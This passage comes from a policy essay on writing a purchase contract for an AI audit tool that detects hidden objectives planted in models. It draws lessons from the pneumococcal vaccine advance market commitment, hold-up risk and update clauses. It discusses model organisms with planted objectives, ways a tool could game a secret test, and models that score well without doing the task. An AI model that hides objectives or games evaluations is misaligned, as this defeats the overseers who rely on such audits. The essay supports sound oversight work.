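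This clause prevents the buyer from spending $100 million on a tool it could download. It also puts the seller at risk if a university publishes an equally good tool in the third year, so the buyer would have to offer more money or accept a smaller margin.

### What a secret test can and cannot fix

Required results such as "finds hidden objectives" sound vague, and sellers are good at meeting the wording of a requirement but not its purpose. A buyer can remove most of the vagueness by publishing how testers will plant objectives, what counts as finding one, the pass mark and some worked examples. Only the individual test cases need to stay secret. Sellers can then use the practice models to estimate their chances of passing, but can't build a tool that recognises the answers.

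Secrecy also protects against the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. METR keeps about 85% of its task suite private for a similar reason. But secrecy weakens with each attempt, because the seller learns something about the cases. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. The tool that finds 60% of objectives has a 17% chance of passing a test of ten, and a 42% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even with fresh cases each time. The specification should limit the number of attempts and require new cases for each.

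A tool can pass a secret test by detecting signs that an objective was planted, without detecting the objective itself. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained model organisms may be easy to interpret partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural. A seller could build a tool that recognises traces of such data, and it would do just as well on unseen cases. Testers can reduce this problem by training the clean copies in the same way on harmless content, so that traces of training alone don't distinguish them from the models with planted objectives. They should also examine how the tool reached its answers, as METR does when it uses software and human reviewers to look for models that scored well without doing the task.

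Secrecy makes the test's mistakes harder to find. Outside engineers could expose the flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems. A seller that fails a secret test can't check whether the cases were fair, and knowing this in advance lowers its estimate of *p*. The buyer could have a second group of experts review every case before the test and show the seller all of them afterwards, but it could then never reuse those cases.

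Even if the test is kept secret, planted objectives may not resemble the ones that ordinary training might produce. If they don't, a tool can pass the test fairly and still miss what the buyer is worried about. The buyer can include cases that arose without deliberate planting, if researchers have confirmed any by then, and pay part of the $100 million only after the tool has been used on real models. But a seller would value a delayed and uncertain payment at less than its face value, so the buyer would have to increase the total.

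## Set a coverage requirement: how the pneumococcal vaccine rule worked

A tool's coverage requirement is the minimum share of the models in use on which it must work. The buyers of pneumococcal vaccines had to set one for strains of the disease, which also change over time. They required a vaccine to cover 60% of cases, measured against a survey fixed in 2008.

### Strains and replacement

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the bacterium that causes pneumococcal disease, has a coat of sugar molecules whose structure varies between strains. Scientists call each variant a serotype and give it a number, sometimes with a letter. *Toward Universal Protection*, a 2025 review, reports more than 100 serotypes but attributes nearly 90% of invasive disease to about 20 to 25 of them. In invasive disease, the bacteria have reached a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood or the fluid around the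 brain.

The vaccines in the commitment are conjugate vaccines, which join the sugars of chosen serotypes to a protein, because children under two respond poorly to the sugars alone. These vaccines protect mainly against the serotypes they contain, and each added serotype makes them harder to manufacture.

Many healthy children carry pneumococci in the nose and throat. After vaccination they carry fewer of the vaccine's serotypes, but other serotypes take their place, and some of those also cause disease. The experts who wrote the vaccine specification knew about this effect, called serotype replacement. Gavi's *Part II*, the December 2008 document that explains the specification, describes a Finnish trial of PCV7, the first conjugate vaccine, which contains seven serotypes. Vaccinated children had 57% fewer ear infections from the vaccine's serotypes and 33% more from unrelated serotypes.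 Ear infections of all kinds fell by only 6%.

Replacement did much less harm in invasive disease. Among American children under five, cases from PCV7's serotypes fell from 80 per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 4.6 in 2005, while cases from all other serotypes rose from about 17 to about 19. In Utah, total cases fell by only 27%. The experts concluded that replacement had so far reduced the benefit of vaccination only slightly, and asked countries to monitor replacement.

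### The rule and the survey behind it

To qualify for the subsidy, a vaccine had to contain serotypes 1, 5 and 14, and its serotypes had to account for at least 60% of the invasive disease isolates in the target region. An isolate is a sample of bacteria that a laboratory has grown from a patient.

The regional shares came from the Pneumococcal Global Serotype Project. *Systematic Evaluation of Serotypes Causing Invasive Pneumococcal Disease among Children Under Five* (Johnson, Deloria-Knoll and colleagues, 2010) later reported the project's results, which pool 60,090 isolates from 169 studies in 70 countries. A manufacturer calculated a vaccine's coverage by adding up the regional shares of the serotypes in it. The manufacturer could also count a related serotype that the vaccine didn't contain, if it had evidence that the vaccine was highly likely to protect against that serotype. For example,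 serotype 6B gives some protection against 6A.

The survey was the best available, but only 20 of the 72 countries that Gavi could support had contributed data. In Africa, results for ten serotypes varied so much between studies that adding or removing a few studies could change the estimate considerably. The experts therefore set the requirement by region, where they considered the figures reasonably robust. A country could buy a vaccine that qualified for its region even if reliable national data suggested that its own strains differed.

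Without the three compulsory serotypes, a vaccine could reach 60% coverage and still miss a very important strain. Serotype 1 causes large outbreaks of meningitis in parts of Africa. Serotypes 1 and 5 were both among the three most common in Gavi-supported countries as a whole, and serotype 14 was the most common in every region.

### Why the minimum was 60%

The experts wanted a vaccine that would prevent a lot of disease and several companies could make. In any one region, a vaccine needed four to seven serotypes to reach 60% coverage. Reaching 80% would have taken two to eight more in most regions and 14 more in Asia. A single vaccine with six or seven well-chosen serotypes could reach 60% in every region, and the experts expected more manufacturers to succeed with a simpler product.

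They also checked the figure against a trial in The Gambia, where a nine-serotype vaccine prevented 50% of all invasive pneumococcal disease and reduced child deaths from any cause by 16%. An economic study had extrapolated from this trial and found that vaccination at $5 a dose would be highly cost-effective in 68 of the 72 countries. The experts could then ask what coverage would reproduce the trial's result:

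disease prevented = coverage × efficacy against the serotypes in the vaccine

A review of all the trials had put efficacy at 88%, so the coverage needed was 50% ÷ 88%, or about 57%. A minimum of 60% leaves a small margin, since 60% × 88% is about 53%.

That margin depends on which efficacy figure the buyer uses. In the Gambian trial, efficacy against invasive disease from the vaccine's serotypes was 77%, and 50% ÷ 77% gives a minimum of 65%. The experts' choice of the pooled figure was reasonable because it uses more evidence, but the calculation is only precise enough to support "about 60%".

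### Which vaccines qualified

Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) had already recommended PCV7 for developing countries with a lot of pneumococcal disease, and 30 Gavi-supported countries had expressed interest in it. However, it couldn't qualify because it contained serotype 14 but not 1 or 5. It also fell short of the 60% coverage requirement in at least one region, because its seven serotypes were the most common ones among young children in North America.

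Three other vaccines qualified. GSK's Synflorix (PCV10) and Pfizer's Prevnar 13 (PCV13) each added serotypes to the original seven. The Serum Institute of India developed the third, Pneumosil, with the non-profit PATH. *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)* (Alderson, Sethna and colleagues, 2021) describes how the developers chose its ten serotypes.

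| Vaccine | Serotypes | Contains 1, 5 and 14? | Coverage by region | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCV7 | 4, 6B, 9V, 14, 18C, 19F, 23F | Only 14 | 49–82% | No |
| Synflorix (PCV10) | PCV7's plus 1, 5, 7F | Yes | 70–84% | Yes |
| Prevnar 13 (PCV13) | Synflorix's plus 3, 6A, 19A | Yes | 74–88% | Yes |
| Pneumosil | 1, 5, 6A, 6B, 7F, 9V, 14, 19A, 19F, 23F | Yes | 71% across Africa, Asia and Latin America | Yes |

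The percentages depend on the counting method. Alderson and colleagues give Synflorix 66% coverage across the same three regions, while Johnson and colleagues found at least 70% in every region, probably because they counted serotype 6A as covered by 6B. Synflorix meets the minimum on either figure, but if the minimum had been 68%, payment would have depended on that one assumption. A buyer of an AI tool should therefore decide in advance which related models count as covered.

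### How the specification dealt with changing strains

The survey changed while the specification was still a draft. On 3 November 2008, the independent committee that judged the vaccines met to review the draft, and WHO received the second version of the survey the same day. According to Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Meeting* (2008), the committee agreed that version 2 should replace version 1, but postponed its endorsement until WHO had examined how much the results depended on the survey's assumptions and updated the supporting text.

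Once the specification was final, the survey was fixed at one version as the standard. Gavi expected periodic updates to the survey, but according to the minutes of the November meeting, these "will not change the requirements for suppliers". Countries would use the updates to choose between vaccines, and Gavi would use them to forecast demand.

This division gave manufacturers a known requirement before they spent years on development, and gave health ministries current information on which strains were making children ill. Manufacturers earned the subsidy only on doses that countries requested, so a vaccine that qualified on old data but covered current strains poorly could still lose sales. Countries appear to have preferred broad coverage, though price, supply and the date of each vaccine's arrival also affected their choices. Secure PCV's *What's new in pneumococcal disease control*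 (2026), a report by a network of vaccine experts, lists 25 Gavi-supported countries that could safely reduce the number of doses per child. Of these, 21 use Prevnar 13, two use Synflorix and two use Pneumosil.

The committee could revise the specification later, but only to make it less stringent, so a vaccine that met the 2008 coverage rule could not fail it after a revision.

Other parts of the specification used floating references, which change when the cited standard changes. A vaccine's immune response had to be no worse than a licensed vaccine's, by the criteria in WHO's 2005 guidance "and any subsequent published guidance". This made a practical difference to Pneumosil, whose developers followed a later WHO document. Their main trial, with 2,250 infants in The Gambia, compared it with Synflorix, which was still in trials when the experts wrote the specification. WHO could in principle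 have made these criteria stricter, even though the committee couldn't.

One criterion required a vaccine's safety to be comparable to or better than that of "the currently licensed" conjugate vaccine. In 2008 that could only mean PCV7, but PCV13 later replaced it, and it is unclear whether "currently" refers to the date of the specification or the date of the assessment. A requirement that an audit tool outperform "the current best method" would be ambiguous in the same way unless it gave a date.

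The experts also allowed for vaccines made from proteins that many serotypes share, which some researchers hoped to develop. A 60% serotype rule makes little sense for such vaccines, so Gavi left their eligibility criteria to be written as candidates progressed, and required a health benefit at least equal to that of conjugate vaccines. WHO's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2007) had already noted that several attributes would need adapting. No protein vaccine has yet used this provision. PATH's project began with protein vaccines but switched to a conjugate vaccine after delays. Secure PCV describes one protein-based candidate as still in early trials in 2026.

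### What happened to the strains

Replacement turned out to be large, though the vaccines still prevented most disease in young children. The evidence comes mainly from PSERENADE, a WHO-commissioned project that collects disease records from countries using Synflorix or PCV13. One of its studies, *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines*, covers 47 surveillance sites in 30 countries. It compares rates of invasive disease before any conjugate vaccine with rates six years after a country introduced Synflorix or PCV13. For children under five, the changes were:

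| | Synflorix sites | PCV13 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Synflorix's ten serotypes | Down 96–99% | Down 96–99% |
| Serotype 19A | Up 1.6- to 2.3-fold | Down 61–79% |
| Serotypes in neither vaccine | Up 2.3- to 3.3-fold | Up 2.3- to 3.3-fold |
| All invasive disease | Down 58–74% | Down 58–74% |

The ranges for the last two rows cover both groups of sites together. Only five of the 47 sites were in Gavi-supported countries, so the results may not hold in those countries, where the commitment mattered most.

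*Serotype distribution of remaining invasive pneumococcal disease* (Garcia Quesada, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), another PSERENADE study, examined cases mostly from 2015 to 2018, after several years of vaccination. Among children under five, Synflorix's serotypes caused 10.0% of remaining cases at sites using Synflorix, and PCV13's serotypes caused 26.4% at sites using PCV13. Both vaccines would have failed the 60% rule if the committee had applied it to these newer data.

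The vaccines would have failed the coverage requirement because they prevented most of the disease caused by the serotypes they cover. Suppose a country has 100 cases before vaccination, and PCV13's serotypes cause 91 of them, the median share at the PCV13 sites. If vaccination cuts those 91 cases by about 95%, some five remain. If the other nine cases rise 2.8-fold, they become 25. The total falls from 100 to 30, but the vaccine's serotypes now cause only 17% of cases. Anyone using current data would have had to estimate which strains would be circulating if vaccination had never started.

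Coverage is also hard to estimate. Garcia Quesada and colleagues couldn't calculate a figure for Pneumosil because it lacks serotypes 4 and 18C. Synflorix and PCV13 had made both rare, and nobody knew whether the serotypes would return in a country that switched to Pneumosil.

Later national data show similar shifts, although the numbers are small. *Genomic characterization of invasive disease-causing Streptococcus pneumoniae in Lebanon, 2003–2025* reports that PCV7's serotypes made up 80.0% of invasive isolates while PCV7 was available only privately, 45.3% once PCV13 was on the private market, and 17.9% after PCV13 joined the national programme. In that last period, PCV13's serotypes made up half of the isolates, so of the vaccines in use or newly licensed, only the 20-serotype vaccine would have passed a 60% test on current data. In Lithuania, which had used Synflorix for a decade, *A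 decade of 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine use in Lithuania* records one isolate of a vaccine serotype in children in 2021–2024, compared with nine of serotype 19A.

Pneumosil's developers responded to this change although the rule did not require them to. They used the Global Serotype Project and other data, and included serotypes 6A and 19A because these were emerging as important causes of disease in the target regions. The vaccine would have qualified without them if it had kept 4 and 18C, as Synflorix did. According to Alderson and colleagues, the developers wanted Pneumosil to match or exceed the coverage of competing vaccines.

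### Two of the vaccines were almost finished

The precedent is weaker evidence for a buyer than it first appears. Gavi's vaccine table in the 2008 document lists PCV10 and PCV13 as already in phase III, the large final trials before licensing, and regulators approved both within about a year. Each vaccine exceeded the coverage requirement by at least ten percentage points in every region, and neither manufacturer had to predict the strains several years ahead.

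Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines, makes a broader criticism in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). It argues that the commitment did little or nothing to speed up research, because a vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and other manufacturers were already developing theirs, and that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price. By MSF's count, Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion of the $1.5 billion, or 82%, and the Serum Institute received $75 million, or 5%. The two vaccines were already in phase III, which supports MSF's point about research. Its other complaints concern price, competition and supply, which a coverage rule couldn't have fixed.

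Pneumosil is the better test of whether such a rule can last. The Serum Institute and PATH began developing the vaccine in 2008, and WHO approved it for purchase by UN agencies in December 2019. Throughout those 11 years, the developers could design to the same coverage requirement. But they also had money from the Gates Foundation and a market outside the commitment, so Pneumosil doesn't show that the rule alone would have persuaded a company to start.

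The buyer in the running example has no product as far along as PCV10 was in its final trials. Even after a trial of existing tools, the buyer will be setting a minimum for a product that nobody has designed.

### The coverage calculation for AI models

To copy the vaccine calculation, the buyer first groups AI models into families. A family could be all the models that a developer has trained further from one base model. A tool's coverage is the combined share of use of the families on which it passes the test. Suppose the audit tool passes on families A, B and C, and that use changes as follows during the three years:

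| Family | Does the tool work? | Share of use at signing | Share of use at delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40% | 14% |
| B | Yes | 20% | 21% |
| C | Yes | 10% | 7% |
| Other families on sale at signing | No | 30% | 23% |
| Families released later | No | 0% | 35% |

Coverage at signing is 70%. By delivery, the combined share of families A, B and C has fallen to 60% of what it was, so coverage is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%. If the contract requires 60% coverage, the tool fails a test that uses the shares at delivery. It passes if the test uses the shares at signing, and the buyer then pays $100 million for a tool that can't audit most of the models in use.

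The buyer can derive its minimum in the way the vaccine experts did:

hidden objectives found = coverage × detection rate on covered models

Suppose the buyer thinks the tool is worth $100 million if it would find 45% of the hidden objectives in models people use, and the test requires a detection rate of 75%. The minimum coverage is then 45% ÷ 75%, or 60%. With 42% coverage at delivery, the tool would find 42% × 75%, or about 32%. If the buyer raised the required detection rate to 90%, it could accept 50% coverage and still reach 45%, which might suit a tool that works very well on a few families.

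This assumes that, relative to use, hidden objectives are equally common in every model family. The vaccine survey needed no such assumption because it counted cases of severe disease, not the much larger number of children who carried the bacteria without becoming ill. A count of model use is closer to a count of carriers, and a rarely used model with access to a power grid may matter more than a popular one that writes emails.

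Compulsory serotypes suggest one remedy, which is to require the tool to work on certain families whatever their share. But naming family A would be a mistake, because its developer may retire it before delivery. The buyer could name a role instead:

> The tool must also pass on the most capable model that each of the three largest developers offers to the public 12 weeks before the test.

The rule for related serotypes is also worth copying. Under a similar rule, the seller could count a fine-tuned version of a model as covered without a full test by showing that the tool still worked on it. The evidence would have to concern hidden objectives, not just how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions.

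### What each kind of test costs the seller

Suppose the seller builds a tool that covers 70% of use at signing and never refits it. The seller expects the covered model families to keep between 40% and 100% of their former share, with every value in that range equally likely. To pass a test that requires 60% coverage of current use, the families must keep at least about 86% of their share (0.60 ÷ 0.70), which has a 24% chance. Even a tool that worked on every model at signing would only just pass if the families kept 60% of their share.

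The buyer could instead combine a frozen 60% test with a lower minimum on current shares, such as 40%. The covered families would then have to keep at least 57% of their former share. The table shows the effect on the seller, assuming the same development cost and 60% chance of technical success as before.

| Coverage test | Seller's chance of payment for a working tool | Expected profit at $100 million | Promise needed to break even | Lowest current coverage the buyer might pay for |
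|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of use at signing | 100% | $20 million | $67 million | 28% |
| 60% of use at delivery | 24% | −$25.7 million | $280 million | 60% |
| 60% at signing and 40% at delivery | 71% | $2.9 million | $93 million | 40% |

The combined test is barely worthwhile for the seller, and it prevents the worst outcome for the buyer. The result depends heavily on the assumed range. If the covered families could shrink to 10% of their former share, the seller's chance would fall to 48% and the project would lose money.

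A seller could raise coverage by refitting the tool. In the example, 58% of use at delivery is in families that the tool doesn't cover. Refitting it to families that account for 18 percentage points of that use would raise coverage from 42% to 60%, enough to pass even the strictest test. A single refit might be enough if one new family had most of the 35 points in the last row of the first table.

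### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

Laboratories can assign almost any isolate to a serotype on an agreed list, and they usually agree on which one. The list does grow. Scientists identified serotype 6C only in 2007, and Johnson and colleagues' survey has no figure for it. By Garcia Quesada and colleagues' count, 6C later caused 6.3% of cases in young children at sites using Synflorix. AI models have no such list. If a developer merges two models, or trains a new one on an old one's answers, somebody has to decide whether the result belongs to an existing family. The specification needs a rule for this, or the seller and the buyer will each choose the grouping that suits them.

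Health authorities also count serotypes routinely. *Global Landscape Review of Serotype-Specific Invasive Pneumococcal Disease Surveillance* found surveillance of invasive disease in 109 of the 138 countries that used PCV10 or PCV13 in 2018. For AI models, most of the figures would have to come from developers, who may count users, requests or tokens and may not publish any of them. Downloads of an open-weight model don't show how much people use it. The buyer should therefore pay for its own survey or get developers to agree to report figures in a fixed format, and should test the survey method once before signing. The AI survey needn't be complete, since the vaccine survey was useful despite its gaps, but an error of a few points could decide a $100 million payment. A tool within five points of the minimum might therefore need a second measurement.

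AI models also change faster than serotypes do. The mix of serotypes took about seven years to settle after a country introduced a vaccine. The retired Claude models stayed in service for a median of 14 months, so a developer working at that pace could replace its models six times in seven years. Secure PCV describes serotypes as "shifting rapidly", but it means a change that health authorities follow from one year's data to the next.

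The most important difference from AI audit tools is that the vaccines themselves largely caused the shift in strains. Low coverage of the remaining disease was therefore partly a sign of success, and the frozen survey protected manufacturers from failing for that reason. The survey also suited countries that hadn't yet vaccinated anyone, because most of its data came from before vaccination. People switch to new AI models for reasons that have nothing to do with an audit tool, so if the tool's coverage drops from 70% to 42%, the tool has become less useful. A frozen survey would hide this from the buyer.

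An audit tool could still cause a kind of replacement. If developers used it to find and remove hidden objectives, those left in commercial models would mostly be ones it can't detect. Testing even a good tool on those would then make it look useless, just as current data would have done to PCV13. Testers can avoid this by planting the objectives themselves, so the test doesn't depend on what developers have removed. The buyer can then use current data to choose the models and a fixed method to plant the objectives.

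Finally, a vaccine manufacturer can't respond quickly to new strains, because a changed vaccine needs new trials. Pneumosil took 11 years from the start of the project to WHO approval. A seller with a suitable interpretability method may be able to refit its audit tool to a new model in weeks. Requiring current coverage, which would have been unreasonable for vaccines, can therefore be fair for an audit tool if the seller gets the list of families and access to the models early enough to refit it.

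## Write the clause that lets the requirements change

Keeping the list of models current keeps the test up to date only while the rest of the specification still makes sense. If developers stop letting testers plant objectives, or if new models reason in a form the test can't examine, somebody has to change the specification itself. The update clause states when and how that can happen. Sellers will distrust it, because a buyer could change the requirements to avoid paying. Without the clause, though, the buyer may have to pay $100 million for a tool that no longer works.

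### How a buyer can hold up a seller

Economists call the seller's side of this dilemma the hold-up problem. Once a seller has spent its $40 million, it will accept any terms that cover its remaining costs, because refusing would not recover the money. Kremer (2000) warned in *Creating Markets for New Vaccines Part II* that a sponsor could then offer a price that covered manufacturing but not research.

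The Center for Global Development (2005) found this weakness in Project BioShield, a US programme to buy vaccines and treatments against bioterrorism. Congress authorised nearly $6 billion but did not commit to a particular price, so the government would still have a reason to bargain once a product existed. The authority also expired after five years, probably before companies could finish developing new products. Many of the companies the Center interviewed felt the legislation had not gone far enough.

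Adding a requirement can hurt a seller as much as cutting the price. Suppose the seller in the example has a working tool, and the buyer then demands a feature that will cost the seller another $60 million. The seller will comply, since $100 million for $60 million of further work is better than nothing. But if it had foreseen the demand, it would have expected to lose $16 million on the project and would not have started. It would have taken on the project only if it expected no more than about $33 million of extra work.

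The seller does worst if the buyer tightens a requirement beyond what it can meet. Let *q* be the chance of that. The project is worth starting only if

$100 million × 0.6 × (1 − *q*) ≥ $40 million

so *q* can be at most one third. This is the earlier two-thirds threshold for *p*, with changes to the requirements as the only risk. Any other risk lowers the limit. Under the wording that names only a result, a seller facing a 28% chance of a jump in architecture had a 71% chance of payment for a working tool. That seller could tolerate a *q* of only about 6%.

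It can be hard to tell a hold-up from fair testing, even afterwards. In the eighteenth century the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. Kremer cites Dava Sobel's account, in which the prize committee favoured an astronomical method and kept demanding improvements and new trials of John Harrison's clock until the king intervened. But the economic historian Paul David told Kremer that the committee's conditions were reasonable.

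Some companies do invest on a weaker promise. In 1996 the British government announced that it would invite bids for a meningitis C vaccine, and in 1999 it asked for 18 million doses. Three companies won orders at about $21 a dose. But a product was already in early development when officials first talked to manufacturers, and the government helped with clinical trials and sped up its reviews. The companies could also sell in other European countries. A company that sold an audit tool to one large customer would be taking a much bigger risk.

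### What flexibility costs the buyer

An example from Kremer suggests that flexibility can cost a sponsor little, though he sees a trade-off between flexibility and a credible promise. A sponsor promises $1 billion for a vaccine, with a 90% chance of paying in full and a 10% chance of reneging and paying half. If both sides judge the odds correctly and don't mind risk, companies will value the promise at $950 million, which is also what the sponsor expects to spend. The sponsor can then make up for its unreliability by promising more.

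In the audit example, if *q* were 40%, the seller would need a promise of $111 million instead of $67 million. The buyer's expected payment for a working tool would still be $67 million.

This works less well for a small company that has borrowed its $40 million, because it can't offset a refusal with other contracts. Sellers may also judge *q* very differently, and the best seller may be the most pessimistic. But the power to change requirements is worth more when the target moves. Kremer's sponsor still wants the vaccine when it reneges, whereas a buyer that refuses an obsolete tool avoids wasting money. The buyer therefore needs a clause that allows changes when the target has moved but not when the buyer merely regrets the price.

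The law already gives sellers some protection. According to Kremer, courts have treated publicly advertised contests as binding contracts, and have generally treated it as a breach when a sponsor changes the rules after a contestant has met the contest's requirements. A seller two years into development hasn't met them yet. Kremer suggests writing the offer as a unilateral contract, which binds the sponsor without any promise from the seller, and adding an explicit promise not to revoke it. *Making Markets for Vaccines* (Barder 2005) reports that the Center's working group thought generally accepted legal practice was enough to build such a contract.

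The pneumococcal documents left a similar gap. Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), which sets out the revised contract, let Gavi and the World Bank amend the main offer in a signed document after consulting the donors. Manufacturers were not parties to that agreement, and Gavi's *Master Definitions Schedule* (2009) prevented anyone who was not a party to a contract document from enforcing it unless the document allowed it. A manufacturer could sign its own registration agreement while the offer was open, and later a supply agreement that could change only with its signature. The buyer of an audit tool should sign a contract with each seller when the seller starts work, and put the update clause in that contract.

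### What triggers a change

A fixed review date is the easiest trigger to plan for, but a major change in architecture may come just after it. The buyer could also review the specification when kinds of models it doesn't cover pass a set share of use, such as 20%. Sellers can watch that share rise and prepare, though someone has to pay for the survey that measures it. The release of a new architecture could also trigger a review. This would give the earliest warning, but people would argue about what counts as new, and it would have missed the reasoning models that leaked unlearned knowledge.

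Gavi let manufacturers ask for a higher price ceiling on every third anniversary of the offer, or sooner if a published price index had risen by 7%. The committee would review such requests at most once a year. An AI buyer could similarly schedule a review every 12 months and allow one early review if the share of uncovered models passes 20%.

Testers could also measure how model changes affect existing tools. At signing, they would choose three tools and record how many planted objectives each one finds. Every six months they would refit the tools to the newest models and repeat the test. If each tool found less than half as many objectives as it did at signing, the buyer could open a review. This trigger wouldn't require a definition of an architecture, although the three tools might share a weakness that the seller's tool doesn't have.

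### Which way the requirements can move

The pneumococcal committee could loosen the requirements but not tighten them, and only after deciding that no manufacturer could develop a vaccine that met them before the offer closed. The second condition protects sellers who can meet the original requirements. Suppose one seller has spent heavily on a tool that finds 75 of 100 planted objectives, and a rival has built a cheaper one that finds 60. If the buyer lowers the pass mark to help the rival, the first seller may lose the $100 million to an inferior product.

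Sellers might also delay if they expect an easier test next year. Kremer discusses the same problem for a vaccine price that rises until companies respond, and argues that companies have no reason to hold a vaccine back unless the price rises much faster than the interest rate. Sellers gain little by waiting if the clause loosens only requirements that nobody can meet.

A clause that allows the requirements to be tightened has to limit the changes. The buyer can list what may change, such as the models on the panel and the ways of planting objectives, and fix everything else. It can also cap each change, for example by letting the pass mark rise by at most five points. A cap on the seller's extra cost is better, because a five-point rise may be easy for one method to meet and impossible for another. If there were no other risks, the seller in the example could accept a cap of up to $33 million,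 but $10 million would leave it a reasonable profit.

### Notice and work already under way

A change in requirements should leave a seller time to respond, and the trial refit described earlier shows how much time that takes. Three months' notice is generous if a refit takes six weeks, but too short for the seller to comply if it takes nine months, as it may have for Google's second set of dictionaries.

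The buyer can also let sellers finish under the old requirements if they have already started. But if this exemption lasts the whole project, the update never affects the tools it was meant to improve. The buyer could let existing sellers choose between the old and new requirements for six months, then apply the new ones to everybody and pay for the extra work. It should also rule out changes in the 12 weeks before a test, except to replace a model that its developer has withdrawn.

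Gavi's 2011 deed replaced contract terms signed 21 months earlier, but left the old terms in force for rights and obligations up to the date of the change. Gavi also fixed a manufacturer's long-term price during the three years of guaranteed orders, after which the committee could raise it.

### Frozen and floating references

Gavi froze the strain survey, but suppliers had to keep up with changes in manufacturing standards. The technical annex to each supply agreement lists WHO recommendations on matters such as sterility and water quality, and applies them along with "any subsequent revisions". If WHO changed a requirement during the contract, suppliers had to implement the change as soon as possible after receiving notice.

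This let WHO make production more expensive for ten years or more after a company had signed. To offset that risk, a manufacturer could ask the committee to review its price if a legal or regulatory change materially raised its costs, provided it supplied cost figures. An AI buyer could divide its requirements in the same way. Rules for storing model weights securely could follow the latest standard, because the seller can usually comply without redesigning its tool. The definition of a hidden objective and the pass mark should stay fixed unless the update clause changes them.

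A single line can make a contract's references to a document mean its latest version instead of a fixed one. Under Gavi's definitions, a reference to any contract document means that document as later amended, provided any necessary consent was given. A seller with a similar line in its contract should check whether amendments require its consent.

A missing date causes a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities. The earlier version set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 rate. The later version refers only to "historical rates". An outsider could have tested the earlier threshold, though with difficulty, but would have to guess which years the later one covers.

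### Requirements left for later

A buyer who can't yet define part of the test might promise to publish the standard before delivery. The same study gives some idea of how such promises work out. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks, on 65 weighted criteria. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

Companies often promised to develop safeguards without specifying them, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that leaving the details for later limits what outsiders can assess before a danger arises.

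Companies also weakened some of the commitments when they revised them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In its August version, xAI said only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. Without a record of the reasons for a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standard. Anthropic did publish its reasoning when it removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally.

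These scores measure published wording, which may differ from what the companies do, and the criteria reward detail by design. Stelling and colleagues also accept that flexibility may be sensible while nobody knows which safeguards work. But a purchase commitment has to be more specific than a policy meant to guide a company's own learning, because sellers need to know what they will be paid for. A seller can't estimate its chance of meeting a requirement left blank, or prove a breach if the buyer fills it in unfairly.

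If the buyer must leave something open, it should write a default into the contract:

> The buyer may publish a revised method for planting objectives up to 12 months before the test. If it does not, the method in Annex A applies.

The buyer should also publish a log of every change, so that sellers have something to challenge. Each entry should give the old and new wording, the evidence that triggered the change and its estimated cost to sellers.

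### Who pays for adaptation

The European Union paid for vaccines to be adapted by agreeing to buy the adapted versions. In May 2021 the European Commission signed a contract with BioNTech and Pfizer for 900 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with an option on another 900 million, for delivery by the end of 2023. The contract covered both the existing vaccine and versions adapted to new variants. After Omicron spread, the Commission and the companies agreed in June 2022 that member states could take adapted doses under the same contract once regulators had authorised them. Regulators first authorised adapted vaccines that September.

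The EU didn't have to predict the variant, because regulators would judge the adapted vaccine once it existed. The companies had a reason to adapt the vaccine because they still had hundreds of millions of doses to deliver. The contract worked less well when demand fell, and in May 2023 the parties amended it so that countries could turn some firm orders into options and spread deliveries over more years.

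An audit-tool seller that receives its whole $100 million on delivery has no such reason to keep adapting the tool. The buyer could hold back part of the money for later versions. Kremer proposed something similar for vaccine quality: a base price for any vaccine that met the minimum requirements, and possible bonuses for more effective ones. The EU example is weaker evidence for the period before delivery, because the companies already had a working vaccine when they signed.

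Earlier payments also make sellers less vulnerable. Suppose the seller can now stop halfway if its prototype fails. Each half costs $20 million. The prototype has a 75% chance of success and, if the prototype works, the finished tool has an 80% chance, for the same 60% overall. If the buyer pays all $100 million at the end, the seller can tolerate a *q* of up to about 42%. If the buyer pays $20 million for a working prototype and $80 million at the end, that limit rises to about 58%.

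The buyer would lose the $20 million whenever a prototype led to no usable tool, which would happen at least 15% of the time. The Center for Global Development notes a similar drawback in contests that reward whoever has made the most progress by a given date. Entrants know someone will be paid, but the sponsor may not get the result it wanted.

### Changes approved in advance

US regulators have a way to approve updates to AI medical devices before the maker carries them out. A significant change to a device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let a maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

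- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method, the performance required and the way the update will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. Any change outside the plan goes through the usual process.

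An audit-tool seller could submit a similar plan after its first trial refit. The plan might cover new models from families the tool already handles, and specify the training texts, the search for settings, the maximum computing bill and a short test of 30 planted objectives. After each refit within the plan, the tool would need to pass only the short test. A model from a new family, or one with state-space layers, would require the full test.

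The plan saves both sides from negotiating over each new model, but it covers only changes that someone foresaw. It also doesn't address the hold-up problem, because the FDA decides whether a maker may sell a device and doesn't promise to buy it.

### Ending the commitment

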